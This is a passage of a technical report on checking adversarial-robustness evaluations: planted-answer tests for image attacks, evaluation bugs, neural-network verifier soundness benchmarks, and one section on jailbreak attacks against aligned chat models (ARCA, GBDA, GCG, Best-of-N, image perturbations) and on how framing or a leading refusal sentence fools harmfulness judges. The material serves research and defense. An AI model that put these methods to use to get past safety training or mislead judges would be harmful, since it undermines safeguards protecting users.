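The original attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, so it found an adversarial example for about 20 of the 512 images, although every image had one. Because of this low score, Zimmermann and colleagues inspected the code and found that the evaluation had not frozen the batch normalization statistics.

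A batch normalization layer rescales each value $v$ inside the network to $(v-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch of images. During evaluation, it should use fixed averages from training. If the fixed mean is 1 and the fixed standard deviation is 2, a value of 3 becomes 1. If the evaluator forgets to freeze these statistics and the batch has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the same value becomes 0.5. The model's prediction for one image then depends on the other images in the batch and changes as the attack alters them, so an adversarial example that works at one step may stop working at the next.

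Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. They do not report the effect of each change separately. In Sarkar and colleagues' own evaluation, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy only from 59.59% to 58.04%, which suggests that freezing the statistics mattered far more.

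The same results show few of the usual warning signs. PGD beat FGSM, which left 67.84% accuracy. Extra steps made little difference, and random restarts changed the result by only about 0.02 points. AutoAttack found more adversarial examples than PGD, as expected. If all these attacks ran on the model with unfrozen layers, they had the same flaw, and comparing them could not expose it. AutoAttack's warning for randomized models might not have helped either, because running the same batch twice gives the same batch statistics and so the same output.

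The corrected attack is still plain PGD, so the model's gradients were already useful to an attacker. The problem was a mistake in the evaluation code, not gradient masking.

The binarization test may also have failed here because the planted point's label changed, which is a simpler explanation than a weak attack. The test's guarantee assumes that the model gives this point the same label every time. If the layers were unfrozen while the evaluators built the test, the point's features depended on the other images in its batch, and its label could have changed by the time the attack ran. No attack could then have scored well. The failure would still have indicated a real problem, but classifying the planted point a second time would have revealed it without any attack.

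### An attack that ignored the detector

ML-LOO, the other unbroken defense, looks for unusual patterns in how a network's answer depends on its input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, give each pixel value $i$ an importance score,

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c ,$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the probability of the class the network chose and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with that one value set to zero. They found that the scores are more spread out for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, and measured the spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. An image with an unusually wide spread is suspicious.

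This works less well on adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence, so the full detector also computes the same kind of score for neurons in the middle layers and combines the spreads with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Yang and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 adversarial examples from each attack and the matching original images, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs.

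The adversarial examples came from standard attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the attack in the original evaluation targeted only the classifier. Yang and colleagues criticized another team's detector, a second neural network, because an attacker with full knowledge could fool the classifier and the detector at once, but the same objection applies to their own detector.

The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test. The total of 0.89 is consistent with the diagnosis that the attack ignores the detector, because such an attack cannot score much more than 1 in total. The scores also show that the detector still rejected many points on the new two-class task.

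Zimmermann and colleagues then built an adaptive attack that uses PGD to increase the classifier's loss while bringing the image's internal features close to those of an ordinary image. This attack needs gradients only through the network's features. Differentiating the detector itself would take a lot of computation, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and each importance score needs its own prediction.

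The adaptive attack scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The 99% is higher than the clean accuracy of most CIFAR-10 classifiers, so it is probably the share of adversarial examples that the detector caught, since Yang and colleagues made them only from correctly classified images. That is a reasonable measure of robustness for a defense with a detector, but only if the attack tries to get past the detector.

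In both cases, a successful attack followed the failed test. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and Zimmermann and colleagues don't explain how they chose these defenses. But one failure was traced to a bug in the evaluation code and the other to a badly chosen attack, so the test can detect more than one kind of mistake.

### Two flawed evaluations that passed

Zimmermann and colleagues count a pass as a positive result, so they call the two flawed evaluations that passed "false positives". In this report's terms, those two evaluations are misses.

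The first miss is EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues. Its evaluators mistakenly told the attack to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label. The two labels match when the model classifies an image correctly, but when it doesn't, the attack pushes the model away from its wrong answer and sometimes corrects it.

Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 images before any attack. The attack fools it on the other 80, but also makes it classify 9 of the 20 correctly. The evaluator would report 9% robust accuracy, although the true value is 0%. The epsilon-ball always includes the original image, because an attacker can leave it unchanged, so all 20 misclassified images should count as failures from the start.

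The binarization test cannot detect this mistake. Its readout must classify the clean image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are always the same. The attack scored a perfect 1.0. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the mistake to a software integration bug, where a component works correctly but another part of the program calls it with the wrong input.

The evaluator would have caught the error by counting every image that the model misclassified before the attack as not robust, whatever happened afterwards. The mistake affects only those images, so it cannot overstate robust accuracy by more than the model's clean error rate. The silent success indicator of Pintor and colleagues might also have caught it. If it judged success by the true label and included the starting point, it would have fired on every image that the attack corrected.

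The second defense the test missed is Feature Scatter, by Zhang and Wang, for which the test was too easy. Random sampling solved more than 75% of the planted tasks even though Zimmermann and colleagues used 9,999 inner points for each image instead of the usual 999, and they could not make the test harder. An attack could therefore have passed despite failing on a fifth of the images that random sampling left unsolved.

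This is a true miss only if the evaluator looks at the 0.95 threshold alone and so accepts a badly flawed evaluation. AutoAttack exposed the flaw by cutting the accuracy of Gomes's Feature Scatter network far below its accuracy under PGD. An evaluator who compared the test score with the random attack success rate would call the result inconclusive.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that using many more inner points might make the test hard enough. Another tenfold increase would require about 51 million passes through the feature extractor for 512 images and may not help much. If the readout separates inner points from boundary points by noise level, extra random inner points add little because they all have nearly the same noise level. Adding inner points at corners of a slightly smaller ball might work better.

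### Three attacks on one defense

The experiment on the defense of Mustafa and colleagues shows that an easy test can hide an attack's weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks, and only FAB kept a perfect score as the test got harder. FAB left 0.71% robust accuracy. PGD, the attack from the defense's own evaluation, left 32.32%, so it overstated robust accuracy by at least 31.6 percentage points. APGD left 8.16% and overstated it by at least 7.4 points.

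An evaluator who tested only PGD at an easy setting could therefore have concluded that an attack with an error of more than 30 points was sound. The random attack success rate would have been the only warning. With Feature Scatter, Zimmermann and colleagues could not reach a hard setting, so they could not separate weak attacks from strong ones.

APGD looks successful because it reduced accuracy from 32.32% to 8.16%, and few evaluators would suspect that it still missed adversarial examples on more than 7% of the images. The binarization test revealed the attack's remaining weakness without a better attack for comparison.

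### Stronger attacks that still failed

Four of the stronger attacks lowered robust accuracy substantially but still failed the test, scoring below 0.95. A failed test casts doubt only on the accuracy that remains after the attack, because the adversarial examples already found are still valid. Each failure is a correct alarm if a better attack could lower that accuracy much further, and a false alarm otherwise.

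The test's alarm was correct for the defense of Mustafa and colleagues, because a better attack did exist. Zimmermann and colleagues took their stronger attack from AutoAttack's collection. It was almost certainly APGD, since FAB kept a perfect score on the test. FAB left the defense with much less accuracy than APGD did.

For Adversarial Interpolation, by Zhang and Xu, the stronger attack also came from AutoAttack, and nobody had adapted it to the defense. Zimmermann and colleagues think better attacks probably exist. Accuracy could still fall further, since Gomes found that a network with this defense kept 39% accuracy under AutoAttack. The test was also easier than usual in one respect, because each image had ten planted points instead of one. Failing an easier test makes it more plausible that the alarm was correct, but this remains unconfirmed without a better attack.

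Mixup Inference is harder to judge. *Mixup Inference* (2019) tested the defense on "oblivious" adversarial examples, which are made without regard to the defense. Under untargeted attacks, a network trained with ordinary Mixup, which blends training images, kept just over 3% accuracy. One version of the defense raised this to between 18.3% and 26.1%, depending on the number of attack steps.

Tramèr and colleagues later broke a version of the defense by averaging gradients over the random mixing. They noted that their attack could be improved further, which suggests that the alarm was correct. But they also explained why random defenses are hard to attack. Most attacks assume that the model gives the same answer each time. An adversarial example for a random model may work on one run and fail on the next, so it is difficult to choose the best of several candidates.

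That randomness could also have caused a false alarm in the binarization test, because the planted points may lose their label between runs. For example, if they keep their label in only 80% of runs, 0.8 may be the best score any attack can achieve.

The fourth case is the honeypot detector of Shan and colleagues, which Bryniarski and colleagues had broken with an attack designed to satisfy the classifier's and the detector's conditions together. Zimmermann and colleagues read the imperfect test score as a hint that a more powerful attack has yet to be found, but here too they offer no such attack, so the hint remains unconfirmed.

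The test settings may also have caused these four failures. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend relaxing the test for each attack, but they kept the decision boundary at its very hard setting of 0.999 for all thirteen defenses and adjusted other settings mainly to keep random sampling from succeeding. An attack that failed at 0.999 might have passed at 0.9 with a large lead over random sampling, and their own procedure would then have accepted it. Nine of the thirteen stronger attacks passed at 0.999, which suggests that the setting was not unreasonable in general. But for the three unresolved cases, scores at several settings, like those for the defense of Mustafa and colleagues, would have shown whether the attacks were weak or the test was too strict.

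## Known answers for language-model attacks and for verifiers

Some failed binarization tests remain unresolved because nobody knows how robust the models are. For a small enough network, a program can calculate the true robustness, so an evaluator can measure an attack's error directly. Researchers have also found cases with known answers for testing attacks on language models, the automatic judges that score those attacks, and the programs that certify a network as robust.

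### The true nearest adversarial example

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim about it, such as "no image within distance $\delta$ of this one gets the label 7". It either proves the claim or returns a counterexample, an input that violates the claim. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used the verifier Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial examples for MNIST handwritten digits. Reluplex handles networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It treats such a network as a set of linear equations plus one either-or condition per unit.

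They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They took the distance it found as the upper limit and zero as the lower limit. They then used Reluplex to check for an adversarial example within the midpoint distance. Finding one lowered the upper limit, and proving that none existed raised the lower limit. They repeated this until the limits differed by at most 0.001, which takes six queries from a starting distance of 0.042.

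The network had three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy. Ten images with nine wrong labels each gave 90 searches. Carlini and colleagues ran all 90 on this network and on an adversarially trained version, under both the $\ell_\infty$ distance and the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the changes to all pixels. The table gives averages over the searches that finished.

| Network and distance | Searches finished | Attack's distance | True minimum | Average improvement |
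|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the second row, which has too few finished searches to be informative, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum on average. The gap affects measured robust accuracy only when epsilon falls between the true minimum and the distance the attack finds. If the nearest adversarial example is at 0.193 and the attack finds one at 0.211, an evaluator using an epsilon of 0.2 wrongly counts the image as robust. At an epsilon of 0.15 or 0.25, the attack gives the right answer.

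Many searches had larger errors than the averages, with the true minimum 30% or 40% closer than the attack's result. An attack that did badly for one wrong label also tended to do badly for the others, so trying all nine labels does not reliably help. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minima were between 21% and 47% closer.

In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the known answer, the attack converged to it, but random steps did not help much. They took the averages as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. But if random starting points seldom lead to the best solution, agreement among many restarts is weak evidence that the attack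 has found it.

The same method can test a defense. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change this result for those images. But in 7 of the 35 searches, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

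### Why exact answers do not scale

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so in the worst case every known method takes time exponential in the number of units. Even with 72 units, Reluplex timed out on more than half of the $\ell_\infty$ searches for the ordinary network. The $\ell_1$ distance adds a ReLU condition for each of the 784 pixels, and Reluplex finished only 6 of 90 $\ell_1$ searches.

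The searches that finished were the easier ones. On the ordinary network under $\ell_\infty$, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, so it was about 0.078 for the other 52. The measured gap therefore applies to images whose adversarial examples were close by.

Carlini and colleagues suggested applying any new defense to a small network and verifying it there, because a defense that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too. TRADES, however, was more likely to mask gradients on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so a small test might have missed the problem.

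Verifiers now handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%), which alone took more than 830 hours of computation.

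For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, at an epsilon of 8/255, the verifier proved robustness for 35.49% of the images and timed out on 1.34%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%. An attack that left 42% robust accuracy on this network would have missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images. The verifier can finish these proofs because a special training method made the networks easier to verify, and clean accuracy is only 57.19%. A test on such a network can expose weak attack code, but it shows little about how the attack would handle an unusual defense.

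### A brute-force test for attacks on text

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, a process called alignment. An attacker searches for text that makes the model comply anyway. PGD does not apply directly because text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker cannot take a small step from one token towards another.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of the best text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA. Each could insert 30 tokens into the user's message and succeeded if the model's reply contained a chosen toxic phrase. On GPT-2, which had no alignment training, ARCA succeeded 67% of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 84% when they came after it. On Vicuna, an aligned chat model, ARCA's success rates were 6% and 8%, and GBDA reached at most 1%. The low rates on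 Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that the attacks were too weak.

To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tasks that they knew had a solution:

1. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia.
2. In front of each piece, they placed up to a million different token sequences, one at a time, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next.
3. They kept the pieces after which GPT-2 nearly always produced the same token but occasionally produced another, and chose the rarest of those tokens as the target.
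4. The attack then had to find a sequence that made GPT-2 produce the target. Any such sequence counted, not only the one that brute force had found.

For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues the name "Barack" with "Obama". But if the text before the name opens a bracket, the model may close it instead. Evaluators can use the closing bracket as a target, since they already know that some context produces it.

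The evaluators chose targets with a rarity of about one in a million and built eight sets of tests, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even two tokens allow about 2.5 billion sequences, and roughly 2,500 of them would be solutions at that rate. The table shows the share of tests each attack solved, including runs in which it could use more tokens than the known solution needed.

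| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests at the original length and less than a third with ten times as many tokens. A thousand random sequences would solve only about 0.1% of such tests, and matching ARCA's 11.1% would take about 118,000. ARCA therefore gets some useful information from the model, but far too little for an evaluator to call a model robust when the attack fails.

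Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failure of these attacks did not show that aligned models resist adversarial inputs, and that the models' true robustness was unknown. They asked that any future text attack at least pass their tests before researchers rely on it. They ran the tests only on GPT-2 because brute force on larger models takes too much computation. However, they reasoned that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

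Carlini and colleagues also had evidence that the aligned models were vulnerable. Some chat models accept images, and PGD works on images because pixel values can change gradually. It made all four vision-language models they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. The language model inside these systems receives an image as a list of numbers in the same form as its encoded text. Some of these lists lead to harmful output, and the researchers conjectured that a better attack would find ordinary text that does the same.

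GCG, a text attack that Zou and colleagues introduced later in 2023, confirmed the conjecture for the models it broke. When GCG fails on a new model, an evaluator must again ask whether the model is robust or the attack is weak, and the brute-force test can help answer that. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because making GPT-2 produce one rare but harmless token is a different task from making a recent chat model write a harmful answer that it was trained to avoid.

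### Checking the judge

With images, an evaluator only has to compare two labels to see whether an attack succeeded. With text, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and most researchers leave this to a judge, usually another language model. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the evaluation counts failed attacks as successes, and the measured robustness is no longer an upper bound on the true robustness.

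Tests for judges also use known answers, in this case human labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used 100 pairs of prompts and answers, about half of them successful attacks. Three experts labelled each pair and agreed 95% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with their majority vote on 88% of the pairs. With only 100 pairs, GPT-4's true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 93%.

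*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports much lower figures from comparing judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. A classifier built for the purpose had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

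Suppose an attack really succeeds on 40 of 100 requests, and these rates carry over. The classifier would report about 47 successes, while the judge with the lowest recall would report about 3. Gao recommends correcting the reported success rate for precision. That removes false successes but does nothing about missed ones. Multiplying the 3 reported successes by a precision of about 0.8 gives 2.4, which is further from 40 than before. The full correction also divides by recall:

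$$\text{true success rate} = \text{reported success rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} .$$

Gao then added harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the harmful text. This reversed 57% to 100% of the language-model judges' verdicts. Adding only a refusal sentence at the start reversed 39% to 88%. A model that apologizes before complying could therefore look much more robust than it is.

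*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on text produced by attacks. Its dataset covers four open models and five attacks, with 6,642 human labels. An automatic judge had marked all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages of answers that people did and did not consider harmful, but it also reports fewer samples at higher harm ratings, which fits the counts.) On a balanced set of 2,746 answers, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

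That last result applies only to hard cases. The dataset leaves out every answer that the first judge classified as harmless, including plain refusals that nearly any judge would recognize, so accuracy over all of an attack's outputs would be higher. Because of this filter, nobody labelled the harmful answers that the first judge missed, and the dataset cannot be used to measure how often judges overstate a model's robustness.

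Attacks that make many attempts can produce false successes because the judge makes mistakes. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, may generate up to 10,000 answers to a request and keep the one that the judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false success in 10,000 attempts is above 99.99%. Best-of-N could then appear to break a model that never gave a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. It also introduces JudgeStressTest, a set of difficult cases for testing new judges.

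### Hidden counterexamples for verifiers

A verifier's proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy only if its code is correct. Checking the code is hard when no attack finds a counterexample, because the verifier's result may be correct. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou marked every case in a benchmark of image transformers as proved, and no other participant could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be invalid because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

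In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with counterexamples at known locations. A verifier that certifies such a network as robust around the input in question must have a bug. Most verifiers first run an attack such as PGD and stop if it succeeds, so Zhou and colleagues had to make the counterexamples hard to find in order to test the proof code.

They worked with random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, random labels, and an epsilon of 0.2 or 0.5. Each network had 20 inputs, and 10 of them got a planted counterexample. Every number in a planted point differs from the original by at least 98% of epsilon, so the point lies close to a corner of the ball. Training then had two aims. The first was to make the network misclassify the planted point $x'$ by a small margin:

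$$L_{\text{planted}} = \max\{0,\; f_y(x') - f_t(x') + \lambda\} ,$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the true class, $f_t$ is the score of the planted wrong class and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training does not increase the lead any further. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find. (As printed, the formula takes $f_y$ at the original input, which would not guarantee a mistake at the planted point. The version here follows the definition of a counterexample in the paper.)

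The second aim was to make the network classify everything else in the ball correctly, using adversarial training against PGD. The two aims conflict, and fixing the network against new attack points tended to undo earlier fixes. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attack points from the last 300 rounds together. In the four settings they compared, this produced between 5.8 and 10 hidden counterexamples out of 10 on average, while training on only the latest round's points produced none.

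Finally, they attacked every network with AutoAttack and with PGD (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each) and discarded any case that either attack solved. Of the 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 remained. On two networks, they measured the distance from the planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point, which averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073. The first network has 25 inputs and an epsilon of 0.5, so a cube with a half-width of 0.00026 would fill about one part in $10^{82}$ of the ball.

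These 206 cases also show that attacks can overestimate robustness. Five million steps of PGD and the full AutoAttack ensemble would both give 100% robust accuracy on them, although the true figure is 0%.

### The bugs it found

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers and found false proofs from three.

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed false proofs on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its mean. On the network with nine hidden counterexamples, both verifiers "proved" all nine cases in one of their two modes. The cause was a library that both use, auto_LiRPA. It assumed that the patches never overlap and silently computed wrong limits when they did. The library's developers used the test cases to fix it.
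- The 2023 version of Marabou claimed false proofs for 29 of 30 cases on one network with tanh units and two transformers. Its developers suspect the interaction with a commercial solver, Gurobi, but have not found the exact cause. The 2024 version made no false claims, though it does not support transformers.
- PyRAT made no false claims, and it does not support transformers either.

The first bug shows why comparing verifiers is not enough. Two teams' tools agreed on false proofs because they shared code. Similarly, several attacks on the teacher-guided defense may have agreed because they all ran on the same unfrozen layers.

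Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs on purpose. In one experiment, they made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shrink the region they check, and the limits they compute inside the network, by a chosen fraction. The tools first claimed a false proof when this fraction reached 0.26 to 0.50, depending on the network. In another experiment, the tools skipped a random share of the subproblems in each proof, and first claimed a false proof when that share reached 0.38 to 0.45.

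They take these results as a sign that the benchmark works, but the bugs had to be very large to be caught. The planted points lie at 98% of epsilon or beyond, so shrinking the region by just 3% excludes them, and a proof for the smaller region could then be valid. The modified verifiers probably failed to finish such proofs within their 100 seconds, since even without the bug they proved fewer than half of the ordinary cases on the same kind of network. A verifier with a moderate bug can therefore pass by running out of time.

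### Known answers in the competition

The verification competition has adopted SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that year's version had a counterexample. This makes the test easy to interpret, but a developer who knows that no proof is possible could avoid it by making the tool give up on these cases. Under the 2026 rules, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and a timeout carries no penalty. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary inputs to prevent developers from avoiding the test this way. The 2026 description says only that some cases hide a counterexample.

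A second benchmark, SAT ReLU, includes both networks known to have a counterexample and networks known to have none. It is built from 100 generated logic puzzles, each of which asks whether some choice of true and false values for up to 100 variables satisfies a list of conditions. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Each puzzle is translated into a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. SAT ReLU can therefore detect both false proofs and false counterexamples, whereas SoundnessBench provides certain answers only for the cases with planted counterexamples.

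The 2026 scoring did not fully use these answers. When two tools disagreed, the organizers accepted a counterexample if it worked when they ran the network themselves. A false proof would not be penalized if no other tool found the hidden counterexample, and SoundnessBench is designed to make its counterexamples hard to find. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using the known answers as ground truth in future.

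The organizers also changed how they treat rounding errors. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the allowed region, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly inside the region. If the network's output breaks the claim only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. SoundnessBench aims for planted counterexamples that break the claim by 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance, so most of them should remain valid.

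### What a guaranteed solution means

The guarantee has a different basis in each setting, and some of the test cases are more natural than others.

| Test | What the evaluator knows | Source of the guarantee | What is unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | The distance to the nearest adversarial example, to within 0.001 | A proof, if the verifier finishes and has no bug | The networks are very small or easy to verify |
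| Brute-force test for text | At least one sequence produces the target | Brute force has already found one | The target is a rare, harmless token |
| Labelled answers for judges | Whether an answer is harmful | The judgment of people, who sometimes disagree | Little, but the choice of answers affects the result |
| SoundnessBench | One point in the ball fools the network | Training put it there, and the designers checked it | The data are random and the point is almost isolated |
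| SAT ReLU | Whether a counterexample exists | The logic puzzle behind the network | The whole network |

The binarization test keeps the defended model's features and retrains only the last layer, so its cases are closer to the real evaluation than SoundnessBench's. The brute-force test leaves the model unchanged and alters only the attacker's goal. Exact verification changes neither the model nor the goal, but it works only on networks that few people would want to defend.

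Whether a test case is artificial matters much less for a verifier than for an attack. A verifier is supposed to be right about every network it accepts, so one false proof shows a bug, however strange the network. An attack can miss counterexamples even when it is working correctly. If PGD fails on the hidden counterexamples of SoundnessBench, that does not show that an evaluator chose the wrong step size or forgot to apply BPDA, since Zhou and colleagues selected those cases because PGD fails on them. A planted example is a fair test of an attack only if a well-configured attack can find it. The brute-force test for text does not fully meet this condition, because brute force was the only method known to solve all of its tasks. Its results show that ARCA and GBDA were too weak to support a claim of robustness, but not that they were badly configured.

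## Checks applied to defenses published since 2024

Most of the evidence on these checks comes from the researchers who designed them, testing defenses whose weaknesses they already knew. Evaluations since 2024 have contained faults that the checks caught or could have caught. In one case, the re-evaluation also contained an error that made the attack look stronger than it was.

### A defense with recognizable gradients

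*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes an image classifier that makes several copies of each image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to several intermediate layers each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

CrossMax limits the influence of any one layer. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is one of its higher remaining values, the third highest in the released code. Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 1), (4, 3) and (0, 20), where an attacker has manipulated the third layer's scores. Averaging would give "dog", with 8 against 3 for "cat". After the subtractions, the scores are (0, −4),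 (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The second-highest values are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the answer is "cat".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an epsilon of 8/255, without adversarial training. They also started from a uniform grey image and followed the model's gradient towards a class for 400 steps, and the result resembled that class. This suggested that an attacker could optimize through the defense, and that the model, like many robust models, relied on features people also use.

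Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated the defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped design the binarization test. The team trained models with the released code and measured 61.8% and 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, which seemed to confirm that the defense was robust.

Two checks contradicted this. In the first, the team plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one of them towards an adversarial example, and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the model's randomness made the surface much smoother but left a large local minimum. Averaging over the randomness instead revealed a stable overall shape with small spikes. The second check was the binarization test, on which the original attack scored 60%, below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues require. Some of the failures may have come from planted points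 whose label changed under the random noise, and the team does not say whether it checked for this. Later attacks confirmed that the original attack was too weak.

The argument from recognizable images failed because generating those images tests the gradient only over large distances. A search that starts from a grey image and has no distance limit can cross many small spikes in the loss, but a search confined to 8/255 gets stuck on them. The unconstrained-attack indicator of Pintor and colleagues would probably have missed the problem for the same reason.

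Zhang and colleagues then built their attack from existing techniques. They ran PGD for 500 steps, then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that substitute, and tested the resulting images on the real model. They added EoT, fine-tuned the transferred images for a few steps on the real model, and restarted the fine-tuning several times. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

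| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the substitute, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| All steps, corrected version of 2025 | 11% | 14% |

The third row alone would have been a warning, because AutoAttack contains two tuned versions of PGD and plain PGD should not beat it by 13 points on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues think the extra steps helped PGD cope with the randomness. Removing CrossMax made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. The images from the substitute also fooled the real model, so CrossMax had hidden adversarial examples without removing them.

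### A bug in the attacker's favour

The last row of the table comes from a corrected version, which the team published in February 2025 under the title *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The first version had reported 4% and 1%. Fort could not reproduce these figures with his own code, which tracked the size of every change. He found the reason in December 2024 by inspecting the team's code, and the team acknowledged the mistake within days.

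*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a bug that let the attacks exceed their 8/255 perturbation limit. Each round of PGD stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but every new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes accumulated. The largest change to any pixel value was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. It could be large enough to turn any image uniform grey by the sixteenth round, and could reach 160/255 after the default 20 rounds.

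According to the corrected version, the changes were up to ten times too large, while Fort gives a factor of up to 20 and shows an example at 83/255. The fine-tuning may also have broken the limit, since it too started from images already changed by the full amount allowed. On CIFAR-100, the first version reported 12.5% after fine-tuning and before any restart, already below the corrected final figure of 14%, but with only 100 images that gap could be chance.

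Checks for weak attacks miss this kind of error because it makes an attack look strong. The faulty attack beat every other attack, so comparing attacks did not reveal the error, and none of the six indicators measures the size of the perturbation. In the binarization test, an attack that can leave the epsilon-ball finds class 1 more easily, so the bug would raise the score unless the test's code also checked that the returned point lies inside the ball. With this error, the measured robust accuracy is also no longer an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

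Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial examples and check them against the perturbation bound with a separate script. PGD's code already limited the change, but it measured the change from the wrong image, so an extra check there would have passed. A separate script can load the original from the dataset, find the largest difference in any pixel value and confirm that all values are valid. It should also rerun the model on the saved image. The first version of the evaluation reran the model, with fresh randomness, but did not measure the distance from the original.

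A network with a proven minimum robust accuracy can also be used to test an attack. The accuracy of Croce and Hein's MNIST network cannot fall below 93.32% within its perturbation limit, so an attack that reduces it further must have exceeded the limit. Looking at a few of the altered images would also have revealed the error here, because noise at 83/255 is plainly visible.

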